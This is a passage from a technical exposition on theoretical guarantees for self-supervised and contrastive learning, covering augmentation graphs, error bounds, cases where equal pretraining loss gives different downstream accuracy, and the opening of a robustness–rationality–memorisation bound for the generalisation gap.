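The augmentation graph has a node for every possible altered copy of an image. The weight w(x, x′) of the edge between two copies is the probability of getting x and then x′ when you pick a random image and alter it twice, starting from the original each time.

Suppose there are six possible crops, three of dogs (D1, D2, D3) and three of cats (C1, C2, C3), and each photo yields one of two crops with equal probability. Dog photos come in three kinds, one for each pair of dog crops, and so do cat photos. Each of these six kinds makes up 16% of all photos. The remaining 4% show both animals and yield either a dog crop or the cat crop with the same number, such as D1 or C1. Two crops of the same photo are identical half the time. If they were independent given the class, they would be identical only about a third of the time.

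Let w(x) be the total weight at node x, which is 1/6 for every node here. Dividing each w(x, x′) by √(w(x)w(x′)) gives the normalised adjacency matrix. The row for D1 has 0.5 for D1 itself, 0.24 for each of the other dog crops, 0.02 for C1 and 0 for the other cat crops.

An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to each node so that multiplying by the matrix scales all the numbers by the same factor, called the eigenvalue.

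| Eigenvectors | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| The same number for all six crops | 1 |
| +1 for dogs, −1 for cats | 0.96 |
| Two that contrast crops within a class, in the same way for dogs and cats | 0.28 |
| Two that contrast crops within a class, in opposite ways for dogs and cats | 0.24 |

Each eigenvalue after the first is the correlation between the numbers that its eigenfunction assigns to two crops of the same photo. A function that separates dogs from cats has a high eigenvalue because two crops of the same photo almost always show the same animal.

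### The spectral contrastive loss

Storing an eigenvector entry for every possible crop of every possible photo is out of the question, so HaoChen and colleagues train a network f to compute the entries. Their spectral contrastive loss is

L(f) = −2 E[f(x) · f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x) · f(x⁻))²],

where x and x⁺ are copies of the same photo and x⁻ is a copy of an independently chosen one. To see why this works, try to approximate each entry of the normalised matrix by √(w(x)w(x′)) f(x) · f(x′). The total squared error is

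constant − 2 Σ w(x, x′) f(x) · f(x′) + Σ w(x)w(x′) (f(x) · f(x′))².

Since w(x, x′) is the probability of a positive pair and w(x)w(x′) is the probability of an independent pair, this is the loss plus a constant. With k features, the approximation has rank at most k, and by the Eckart–Young theorem the best such approximation uses the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The learned features are these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, up to a rotation and a positive factor for each node. Neither the rotation nor these factors affect what a linear probe can classify. Saunshi and colleagues' Quad loss recovers the eigenvectors of the substitutability matrix for much the same reason.

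With two features, the best network in the example gives every dog crop the vector (1, 0.98) and every cat crop the vector (1, −0.98). Its loss is −1.92. The sign of the second feature distinguishes dog crops from cat crops.

### The bound and its two quantities

The first quantity, α, is the lowest possible error rate when guessing a photo's class from a single altered copy. In the example it is 2%, because 4% of photos show both animals and half of their crops show the wrong one.

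The second quantity, ρₘ, is small when the nodes can be split into m groups with little edge weight between them. Each group in a split has some fraction of its weight on edges that leave the group, and the split is scored by the largest of these fractions. ρₘ is the lowest score that any split into m groups can achieve. Splitting the six nodes into dogs and cats gives ρ₂ = 0.02. Any split into three groups must divide the dogs or the cats, so ρ₃ is 0.48.

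For r classes and k ≥ 2r features, HaoChen and colleagues prove that the best linear probe has an error of at most order

α / ρ²,

where ρ stands for ρₘ with m = k/2, rounded down, and the order hides constants and logarithms of k. The probe classifies a photo by a vote over its altered copies. A class may consist of several separate clusters, such as breeds of dog, provided that k is more than twice the total number of clusters.

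For two classes, the proof goes roughly as follows when all copies are equally likely.

1. Let g be 1 for copies whose likelier class is "cat" and 0 for the others. Two copies of the same photo have different values of g with probability at most 2α.
2. Write g as a sum of eigenvectors. A component with eigenvalue λ contributes 1 − λ times its mean square to half of that probability. The part of g outside the top k eigenvectors therefore has a mean square of at most α/(1 − λ), where λ is now the next eigenvalue after those k.
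3. A linear function of the features reproduces the rest of g exactly. By a version of Cheeger's inequality, 1 − λ is at least of order ρ², up to a logarithm.

With two features in the example, step 2 bounds the mean squared error by 0.02/0.72 = 0.028. The true error is zero, because g is a combination of the first two eigenvectors. Step 3 is much looser. The theorem requires at least four features, and with four, α/ρ² is 0.02/0.02² = 50, which makes the bound vacuous. The ratio falls to 0.09 with six features, but that is as many features as there are nodes.

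HaoChen and colleagues did not estimate α or ρ for real images, so nobody knows whether the bound is vacuous there. They expect α to be exponentially small in the dimension of the data while ρ shrinks only polynomially. For a mixture of smooth clusters with Gaussian noise as the augmentation, they prove only that α shrinks at least polynomially, which is still enough to make the error bound small. We can't estimate α or ρ by simply counting the links between images in a dataset, because the links are in the population of all images, and two training images almost never produce the same altered copy.

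Their experiments do show that the loss is practical. Features trained with it reached 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.6% for SimCLR, and 67.0% on ImageNet after a short training run, compared with 66.5% for SimCLR.

With finite data, the bound gains a term for the labelled examples and another for the unlabelled ones. The second depends on the network's Rademacher complexity, so the bound again loosens as the network's capacity grows. If this complexity is √(R/n) on n images, HaoChen and colleagues put the number of unlabelled images needed for an extra error of e at about m⁶R/(e²ρ⁴), where m is the number of clusters. With ten clusters, e = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, this comes to 10¹² × R images, ignoring constants, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

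### Concentration within a class

In *Towards the Generalization of Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Huang, Yi and colleagues replace the graph with distances. They define the augmented distance between two photos as the smallest distance between any altered copy of one and any altered copy of the other. Photos of a black dog and a brown dog can be far apart but become close after cropping and conversion to greyscale. An augmentation is a (σ, δ)-augmentation if each class has a main part that contains at least a fraction σ of the class and in which any two photos are within augmented distance δ.

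Suppose that training brings the features of all copies of a photo within h of each other, and that changing an image changes its features by at most L times as much. Then any two photos in the main part have features at most 2h + Lδ apart. The features differ by at most h between each photo and its copies, and by at most Lδ between the two photos' closest copies.

If the class averages are far enough apart, a classifier that picks the nearest average, which is a kind of linear classifier, has

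error ≤ (1 − σ) + u,

where u is the fraction of photos with two copies whose features are more than h apart. This version assumes that photos from different classes never produce the same copy. A more general version adds t, the fraction of photos that augmentation can carry out of their class. In the six-node graph, t and u are both 4%, because photos of both animals can yield crops with very different features. All other photos of a class share crops with each other, so σ = 1 and δ = 0, and the bound is 8%.

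The condition on the class averages is demanding. If the averages are at right angles and the features have length r, it requires

2(1 − σ) + u/p + σ(Lδ + 2h)/r < 0.27,

where p is the probability of the rarest class. With ten equally common classes and σ = 0.9, the first term is already 0.2. Even if h and δ are zero, u must be below 0.7%.

Huang and colleagues computed 1 − σ on CIFAR-10 for ten pairs of alterations and found that it closely tracked SimCLR's error. Cropping with colour distortion had both the lowest 1 − σ and the lowest error. In a separate experiment, SimCLR reached 89.8% accuracy with five kinds of alteration. Removing flips, then colour distortion, then greyscale conversion lowered accuracy to 88.5%, 83.5% and 63.2%. These results are good evidence that concentration matters, but they test only one term of the bound. The bound also depends on L and the worst disagreement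 between copies of each photo, so its value on CIFAR-10 remains unknown.

### Augmentation complexity

Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning via RKHS Approximation and Regression*, remove the network's complexity from the bound altogether. They replace it with the augmentation complexity κ, defined by

κ² = the largest value, over inputs x, of Σ p(a|x)² / p(a).

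The sum runs over altered copies a, where p(a|x) is the probability that altering x gives a, and p(a) is the average of this probability over all inputs. The complexity measures how much a copy reveals about its original. κ² is M if every copy identifies which of M equally likely inputs it came from, and 1 if all inputs produce the same copies with the same probabilities. In the six-node graph, each photo produces two crops, each with probability 1/2, and each crop has an overall probability of 1/6, so κ² = 2 × (1/4)/(1/6) = 3.

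The analysis uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, in this case by how much their altered copies overlap. It assumes that the target is an average, over the copies of an input, of some function that varies little between those copies. For a target with mean square at most 1 and labels without noise, the bound has the form

mean squared error ≤ approximation error + Cκ√(S/n),

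where n is the number of labelled examples, S is the sum of the d + 1 largest eigenvalues of the augmentation graph, and C covers the constants. The approximation error depends on how close the encoder's d features come to the top d eigenvectors.

The encoder can be any network of any size, as long as it isn't too far from those eigenvectors. The probe has to use features averaged over many augmented copies, and a limit on the probe's size, measured by the kernel, keeps it from fitting noise.

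Always predicting zero has an error of at most 1 here. The largest eigenvalue is 1, so S is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous unless n exceeds C²κ².

Zhai and colleagues measured κ for masked language modelling, in which a model fills in hidden words. They took passages of up to 64 tokens from Simple English Wikipedia and used BERT, a pretrained masked language model, to estimate how likely each original was given its masked version. With 15% of tokens masked at random, ln κ² was about 346, so κ² is about 10¹⁵⁰. With 80% masked, ln κ² was 160. Even the lowest value for any masking scheme, about 85, would require more than 10³⁶ labelled examples if C is near 1, so the bound is vacuous on this data. These figures are 99th percentiles, so the true maximum is higher still.

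κ² is large because a masked passage nearly determines the original. Even for strings of 64 random +1s and −1s, masking 15% of the entries gives κ² = 1.85⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁷. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that real data have a simpler structure that prevents this exponential growth, but their measurements don't show this.

The complexity might still be useful for comparing augmentations. When Zhai and colleagues pretrained a large language model at several masking rates, the gap between training and test accuracy on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question, shrank steadily as masking increased. On the sentiment task SST-2, the gap shrank until 40% masking and then grew. They suggest that heavier masking destroys information about sentiment, which would violate their assumption about the target. But the theory covers only frozen features, and they fine-tuned the whole network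 in these experiments because probes on frozen features reached little more than 70% accuracy even on the training data.

### Augmentation and architecture together

A bound that ignores the encoder's architecture can't explain why one network learns better features than another from the same augmented images. *The SSL Interplay* (Cabannes et al., 2023) includes the architecture through a kernel chosen in advance, whereas the kernel in Zhai et al. comes entirely from the augmentation. The chosen kernel assigns each function a complexity, which stands for how hard it is for the architecture to represent. Training then favours functions that are simple and stable under augmentation.

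In the simplest case, training ranks functions by their eigenvalue minus a penalty times their complexity. Suppose the contrast between dogs and cats has eigenvalue 0.96 and complexity 10, and a contrast within the classes has eigenvalue 0.28 and complexity 1. With a penalty of 0.1, the first scores 0.96 − 1 = −0.04 and the second 0.28 − 0.1 = 0.18, so the network learns the less useful contrast. With a penalty of 0.01, the scores are 0.86 and 0.27, and it learns to tell dogs from cats. The same augmentation can therefore succeed or fail depending on the architecture and the strength of regularisation. These complexities have no direct counterpart in a trained deep network, so the analysis explains the interaction but doesn't give a numerical bound for one.

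*A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) starts from a desired set of features and derives the augmentation that would produce it. Different architectures need noticeably different augmentations to reach the same features. The best augmentations also need not resemble natural views of an image, since they only have to remove the unwanted directions in feature space.

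### Which distribution of features is best?

Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that when the downstream task is unknown, features should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Their method trains a network to give augmented copies of an image similar features. A second loss term, SIGReg, projects the features onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard normal distribution. A large network trained this way reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe.

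Their argument for linear probes compares two sets of features with the same information and the same total variance. If the features have unequal variances, the weights fitted by least squares vary more between training sets. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 1, the total variance of the weights is about five times as large. But this alone doesn't make the predictions worse, because without regularisation, multiplying a feature by ten divides its fitted weight by ten and leaves the predictions unchanged.

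Balestriero and LeCun prove that, with a penalty on large weights, unequal variances always make some task harder. Suppose two features have variances 0.1 and 1.9, and the penalty shrinks the weight on a feature of variance v by a factor of v/(v + 0.1). A task that depends on the first feature keeps only 50% of its signal, compared with 91% if both variances were 1. But a task that depends on the second feature keeps 95%. Equal variances are therefore best for the worst-case task, but not for every task. The features learned with the spectral contrastive loss have variances proportional to their eigenvalues, which helps tasks whose answers don't change under augmentation.

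Balestriero and LeCun also prove that the isotropic Gaussian minimises a measure of bias for nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors. These results rank distributions of features and don't bound the error of any particular encoder, so there is no bound that could be vacuous. An encoder that turned every image into random Gaussian noise would have the ideal distribution, but its features would be useless.

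Das and Chaudhari (2026) measured LeJEPA's features in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* and found that they do not have an isotropic Gaussian distribution. They also built batches of 256 feature vectors that used only 32 of 64 dimensions, adjusted them to minimise SIGReg, and found that SIGReg's test accepted 90% of the batches as isotropic Gaussian. Increasing the batch size made the test more sensitive, but increasing the number of random directions did not.

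The two parts of LeJEPA's loss also conflict. When copies of an ambiguous image disagree, shorter feature vectors reduce the penalty for the disagreement, so a vector's length comes to depend on its direction. Length and direction are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. Das and Chaudhari compared SIGReg with a stricter regulariser that controls the lengths, the directions and their independence, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The stricter regulariser raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.0%. Dropping the independence requirement raised it to 81.0%, so the best features for this task were not isotropic Gaussian.

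## When equal pretraining loss gives different downstream accuracy

Loss-based guarantees show that a model with a low pretraining loss yields a good classifier. They don't show that, of two models, the one with the lower loss has the better features, because they only bound downstream error from above. Theorem 4.1 gives the same upper bound for every model with a given ε, and each model's actual error can be anywhere below it.

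In the four-word example, suppose film reviews make up a thousandth of the corpus. One model is perfect on all other text but gives "good" and "bad" a probability of 0.2 each after every review. Its KL divergence on reviews is 0.052 nats, so its ε is 0.00005, yet its probabilities contain no information about sentiment. A second model has the same ε but makes all its mistakes outside the reviews, so a classifier that uses its probabilities can be perfect. With B = 5 and γ = 0.001, the bound on the hinge loss is 1.6 for both models, so both are consistent with it.

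Even models with identical probabilities can differ in their internal features, which linear probes normally use and Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover.

If some model has the lowest possible loss but useless features, any bound that depends only on the data and the loss must hold for that model too. The bound is then vacuous for every model with the same loss, including those whose features are useful.

### Swapping images without changing the loss

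Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) constructed contrastive learning models with equal pretraining loss but different downstream accuracy in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. They considered augmentations that never overlap, so each altered copy could have come from only one image. The augmentation graph then has no edges between copies of different images.

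Suppose a dataset has two dog images and two cat images, and an encoder maps every augmented copy of a dog to +1 and every augmented copy of a cat to −1. If we swap the features of one dog with those of one cat, the contrastive loss stays the same, because copies of the same image still share the same features and each position still has two images. But each position now has one dog and one cat, so no classifier on these features can beat 50% accuracy.

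The general proof covers N equally likely images, half of them in each of two classes, and an encoder with d features.

1. Replace the features of all copies of an image with their average. By Jensen's inequality, this cannot raise the contrastive loss.
2. Permute these average vectors among the images. The loss treats all images alike, so it stays the same.
3. Count the labellings. Permuting the vectors has the same effect as permuting the labels, which can produce every split of the N points into equal halves, nearly 2^N in all. Linear classifiers on d features can produce only about N^d labellings. Even if each classifier may make many mistakes, there are too few of them to cover all the splits, so some permutation defeats them all.

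For that permutation, the best linear classifier has an error of at least 1/2 − O(√(d log N / N)). With a million images and 128 features, the constants in the proof give an error of at least 47%. SimCLR requires features of length 1, so the averaging in step 1 isn't allowed, but a similar swap works if every image goes through the same random alterations.

The shuffled encoder assigns features to images arbitrarily. A particular network may be unable to represent it, or training may be unlikely to find it. A useful bound for augmentations that don't overlap must therefore account for the architecture or the training algorithm.

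### What the architecture rules out

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues showed the effect on artificial data. Each input is a list of 50 entries, all +1 or −1, and a linear function of the first ten determines the label. Augmentation multiplies the other 40 entries by a random number between 0 and 1. This preserves their signs, so one can recover the original input from any augmented copy. The augmentation still looks helpful, because it changes only entries that don't affect the label.

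| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, built by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Shuffled, built by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The trained encoder with the highest loss, the linear one, has the best features. A linear encoder can't compute the sign of an entry. Across two copies of the same input, the values of an irrelevant entry have a correlation of only 3/4, while those of each of the first ten entries have a correlation of 1, so a linear encoder relies mainly on those ten. A nonlinear network can also extract the signs of the irrelevant entries, which are as stable across copies as the first ten entries.

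For linear functions of fixed features, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues proved a bound that depends on the encoder's excess loss, which is the difference between its loss and the best loss in its own class. In a version of the example where one of the first ten entries is the label, the error is at most 320 times the excess loss. This bound is informative only when the excess loss is below about 0.0016, but no bound that ignored the architecture could be informative at all. They have no corresponding result for deep networks.

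Saunshi, Ash and colleagues also kept the augmentations of different CIFAR-10 images from overlapping by overwriting 16 pixels of each copy with a code that identified the original image. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which both process images as patches, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet-18, but classifiers using their features did barely better than guessing. The ResNet made little use of the code and still classified well. With the usual SimCLR augmentations, all three architectures behaved similarly. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because both the loss and the accuracy were measured on unseen images.

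Experiments on text gave similar results. On AG News, with copies made by deleting 30% of an article's words at random, a model that averages word vectors reached about 90% accuracy, while a transformer with a lower contrastive loss failed. A recurrent network also failed when each copy was one half of an article. The transformer and the recurrent network both did well once the full article was also allowed as a copy, although this should make copies of different articles overlap less.

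It is harder to establish how often ordinary augmentations overlap. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from one class a new augmented copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. They also proved that when copies are this easy to identify, the bound of HaoChen and colleagues multiplies any excess contrastive loss by a factor on the order of 10,000 or more. But the links that matter to that bound can pass through images outside the sample of 5,000, so the experiment doesn't show that the augmentation graph is disconnected.

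HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, responded by including the architecture in the analysis. They show that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores others. It can therefore have far fewer features than the data have clusters, whereas the earlier theorem needed more than twice as many features as clusters. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when the sampled pairs in contrastive learning are not diverse enough, the encoder fails to recover the structure behind the data, however many examples it sees, unless its architecture constrains it.

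### Language models at the minimum loss

When comparing language models with equal losses, it helps to know the lowest possible loss, but this is unknown for real text. Liu, Xie and colleagues (*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, 2022) therefore generated text from known sources: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. They could then compute the true probability of each masked word and train models until the loss was close to its minimum. They could also generate unlimited fresh text, so the models could not overfit.

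They varied three things while the loss stayed almost constant.

- **Training length.** Downstream accuracy continued to rise after the pretraining loss had levelled off. In two of the experiments, it rose by 1.6 and 4.0 percentage points.
- **Model size.** Larger models had better features than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. The gains with a linear probe were 6.9 points for the grammar, 4.5 for the hidden Markov model and 2.0 for the language model's text.
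- **Training algorithm.** An adversarial method added a second objective, designed to make the features worse for downstream tasks without raising the pretraining loss.

The third comparison used a transformer with 235 million parameters, trained on text from the grammar. The downstream tasks were to identify hidden grammatical symbols at particular positions in a sentence's parse tree. Liu and colleagues also fitted a linear probe directly on the true word probabilities, which have the lowest possible pretraining loss.

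| Features | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Transformer, adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial result shows that a model can have bad features at almost the same loss, although nobody would train a model that way by accident. The last row is more relevant to Theorem 4.1. The true probabilities have the lowest loss in the table and the worst accuracy, so the theorem's explanation can't account for the transformer's success on these tasks. Some of the difference could come from fitting the probe with limited labels, since missing information and poor estimation can both lower accuracy on new data. GPT-2's features also did better than its word probabilities, but only in comparisons that used a few of the probabilities or a random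 projection of them.

### Flat minima

Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and that models at flat minima have better features. They measure flatness with the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. A smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. Because text is random, even a perfect language model can't predict every word, so the adjustments never die out and the weights keep jittering around the set of minima. At a minimum, the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that, for a small learning rate η, the weights drift along the set of minima towards a smaller trace of the Hessian, over a number of steps proportional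 to 1/η².

The measurements fit this account. On a third grammar task, ordinary training gave a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while adversarial training gave a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. As model size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. To compare sizes fairly, the paper treats each small model as a special case of a large one, with some weights duplicated. A large model can therefore reach any minimum available to a small one, and perhaps a flatter one.

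Liu et al. prove that flatness leads to good features only for a toy language of brackets. Each sequence has equal numbers of left and right brackets, and the model must fill in a hidden one. A network can do this with two neurons that compute the difference between the numbers of left and right brackets, or with many neurons that have random weights. Both solutions have zero pretraining loss, but the two-neuron solution is the flattest. The downstream task is to compute the same difference for arbitrary sequences. With the flattest features, an output layer fitted to n labelled sequences solves it exactly with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n).

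Flatness alone can't determine whether features are useful, because flatness also depends on how a network divides a computation among its weights. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and its loss is (ab − 1)². The trace of the Hessian is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, but the model computes the same function in both cases.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested the flatness explanation on fine-tuned language models using a closely related measure, the Fisher trace. The trace changed with learning rate and batch size as the theory predicts, but among models with matched loss, it did not reliably indicate which would perform better. Because these models had already been fine-tuned, the result doesn't directly contradict the findings on pretrained features, but it counts against flatness as a general explanation.

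### Information that the softmax discards

The next-word prediction loss does not fully determine a model's word scores, because the softmax ignores a constant added to all of them. *Connecting Pre-trained Language Models and Downstream Tasks via Properties of Representations* (Wu, Lee and Ge, 2023) shows that a classifier on these scores can fail as a result.

Suppose a language model gives "good" a score of 2 after positive reviews and 1 after negative ones. A second model gives the same scores, except that it adds 1 to every word's score after negative reviews. Both models predict the same probabilities and so have the same loss, but the second gives "good" a score of 2 after every review. A classifier that uses only this score can't tell the second model's positive reviews from its negative ones. A classifier that uses the difference between the scores of "good" and "bad" still can, because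 the added 1 cancels.

Rare words cause a different problem. Lowering the score of a word with probability p by s increases the KL divergence by at most 2sp. If "flawed" has a probability of 0.00001, lowering its score by 5 increases the divergence by at most 0.0001 nats, yet it could reverse the decision of a classifier that relies on that word. Linear probes on features can use the log-ratios of rare words, but the pretraining loss does little to ensure that these ratios are right.

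Wu and colleagues restore a guarantee under two conditions. First, the task must not depend on differences among words whose scores fall below a threshold. Second, the features must contain a reference point for the scores. This reference point is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores of all but the most probable words. Adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the reference point, so subtracting the reference point from a word's score cancels the constant. The second condition holds if multiplying the features by a fixed vector, the anchor vector, gives approximately the reference point. A classifier can then do the subtraction using the features alone.

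Wu and colleagues tested the condition on about 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia text with several versions of GPT-2 and OPT, a family of models from Meta. The quantity was around 10 and varied widely between contexts. The best anchor vector usually predicted it with a mean squared error several orders of magnitude smaller, though the fit was worse for GPT-2 Medium and OPT-350M. The pretraining loss doesn't require an anchor vector to exist, and they don't know why one does.

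Under these and some further conditions, the classification error is at most

288ε / (γq²M²),

where q is the smallest total probability of the words used for the reference point, and M is a normalised margin that measures how clearly the ideal classifier separates the classes. The error falls in proportion to ε instead of √ε because every example must have this margin. With γ = 1, q = 0.5 and M = 1, the bound is 1,152ε, which is below 50% only if ε is less than about 0.0004 nats. The theorem requires M to be below 6, so even the most favourable values give about 8ε. At the rough estimate of 0.15 nats for Kimi-K2-Base, that is 120%.

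### Longer pretraining and fine-tuning

All of these guarantees and most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons are for frozen features. Fine-tuning also changes the network's weights, so pretraining can affect the result in another way.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after fine-tuning on a dataset of conversations, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3% on an instruction-following test and about 2% on ARC, a set of science questions. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

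They attribute the decline to increasing sensitivity to changes in the weights. In smaller models trained from scratch, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. As pretraining continued, the loss after adding noise therefore fell and then rose. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Lower learning rates reduced the damage, but sometimes the models also learned the new task less well.

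A two-layer linear network shows why this can happen. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the pretraining loss by σ² but makes the network more sensitive to noise. If the network has width d and the noise has variance v, this sensitivity adds a penalty of 2dvσ. With d = 100 and v = 0.0025, the penalty is 0.5σ. A pattern of strength 2 is worth learning because it reduces the loss by 4 and adds a penalty of 1. A pattern of strength 0.3 reduces the loss by 0.09 and adds a penalty of 0.15, so learning it makes the final model worse.

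A linear probe doesn't change the pretrained weights, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect worse frozen features. Springer and colleagues also see no conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that longer training helps, because those benefits appeared after the loss had converged, and the loss rarely converges when models train on web text.

More recent work suggests that the damage depends on the training recipe as well as the length of training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) relates the rise in loss to the curvature in the direction of fine-tuning times the squared distance the weights move. A pretraining method that seeks flat minima reduced this curvature, as did higher peak learning rates. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the growing curvature to lowering the learning rate during pretraining. However,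 a direct test on a 3-billion-parameter model found similar curvature whether or not the learning rate was lowered. This test is weak evidence because it lasted only 2,000 steps and used different data from the original run.

The way a model is moved from pretraining to fine-tuning also matters. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that mixing pretraining text into fine-tuning, or changing gradually from the pretraining loss to the fine-tuning loss, reduced the harm from overtraining in OLMo-1B.

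Even when models are trained on the same amount of text, the one with the lowest pretraining loss may not do best on downstream tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but those models did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

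### Coverage as an alternative to cross-entropy

Another way to use a pretrained model is to sample several answers and keep the best, which works if a program or another model can check them. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that cross-entropy is the wrong measure for this purpose. They propose the coverage profile, the probability that an answer drawn from the true distribution is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model. When this probability is low, about N samples are usually enough.

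Suppose every question has one right answer. Model A gives it a probability of 13.5% on every question. Model B gives it a probability of 100% on 98% of questions and e^(−100), which is practically zero, on the rest. Both have a KL divergence of 2 nats from the truth. With five samples per question, A produces the right answer at least once on 52% of questions and B on 98%. With a hundred samples, A almost always succeeds, while B stays at 98%. The coverage profile distinguishes the models because it depends on how the log loss is distributed across questions, while the KL divergence is only the average.

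A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage, because the coverage profile is at most KL / ln(N/e). For both models, this bound is 0.55 at N = 100. But the KL divergence is measured over the whole answer, so it usually grows with the answer's length. At 0.15 nats per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 150 nats, and the bound is informative only for more than 10^65 samples.

Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that training on cross-entropy can still produce good coverage. If an answer has a true probability of 0.0001, a training set of 1,000 examples will probably not contain it. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives it probability zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The coverage profile is only 0.0001, because the model misses only that answer. Their general theorem assumes that the model class contains the true distribution, and its bound on coverage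 does not depend directly on the answer's length.

In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did. Nobody can measure coverage directly on real text, because the true distribution is unknown, but Chen, Huang and colleagues give a way to choose between checkpoints. They compare each checkpoint with every other one, counting the held-out answers to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. They then choose the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In their experiment, this method found better checkpoints for repeated sampling than choosing the lowest KL divergence did.

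Coverage doesn't solve the problem for linear probes, because it depends only on the probabilities a model gives to its answers. Two models with identical probabilities have the same coverage even if the features the probe is trained on differ.

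## Splitting the generalisation gap into robustness, rationality and memorisation

A probe fitted on good features may still do much better on its training images than on new ones. Bansal and colleagues bound this difference, the generalisation gap, without assuming anything about how the pretext task relates to the labels. Their bound applies to two-stage procedures, which they call SSS ("self-supervised + simple") algorithms.

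1. Pretraining takes the images x₁, …, xₙ without labels and produces an encoder r.
2. Fitting takes the features r(x₁), …, r(xₙ) and the labels y₁, …, yₙ and produces a simple classifier g, such as a linear probe.

The final classifier is f(x) = g(r(x)). The encoder r stays frozen during the second stage, so the labels affect only g. Both stages use the same n images.

### Fresh images and reused images

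Suppose first that the labelled images are fresh, meaning that they were not used to train the encoder. Fitting a probe is then ordinary linear classification with r(x) as the input, and the countable-hypothesis bound applies. This bound requires that, for any fixed probe, the expected accuracy on the labelled images equals the accuracy on new images.

A CIFAR-10 probe on SimCLR's features has 20,490 parameters. If two bits are enough for each, there are 2^40,980 possible probes, and with 50,000 fresh images the generalisation gap is at most about 53 percentage points. This bound is loose, but it doesn't depend on the size of the encoder.

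The two may differ when images are reused, because the encoder may compute unusual features for images it has trained on. Counting every possible encoder as well as every probe would fix the argument, but a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, which at four bytes each would make the bound about 7,400 percentage points.

Pretraining on half of the images and fitting the probe on the other half would avoid the problem, but it would leave less data for each stage and wouldn't explain why the usual practice works.

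### Four accuracies

Bansal and colleagues study the gap by adding noise to the labels. In their η-noisy experiment, they keep each training image's label with probability 1 − η, and otherwise replace it with one picked uniformly from all the classes. They then fit the classifier again. A random replacement is sometimes right by chance, so with ten classes and η = 5%, only 4.5% of the labels end up wrong, or about 2,250 in CIFAR-10. Pretraining doesn't use labels, so an SSS algorithm only has to refit the probe.

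The bound uses four accuracies.

| Accuracy | Labels used for fitting | Images it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Original | All training images |
| Test | Original | New images |
| Train(η) | Noisy | All training images |
| NTrain(η) | Noisy | Training images with a wrong label |

All four compare predictions with the true labels. If a photo of a dog is wrongly labelled "cat", a prediction of "dog" counts as correct. NTrain(η) is therefore high if the classifier ignores wrong labels and low if it memorises them.

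### The RRM bound

Adding and subtracting the two noisy accuracies gives

Train − Test = [Train − Train(η)] + [Train(η) − NTrain(η)] + [NTrain(η) − Test].

Each bracket can be positive or negative. Replacing the negative ones with zero can only increase the sum, so

generalisation gap ≤ robustness gap + memorisation gap + rationality gap,

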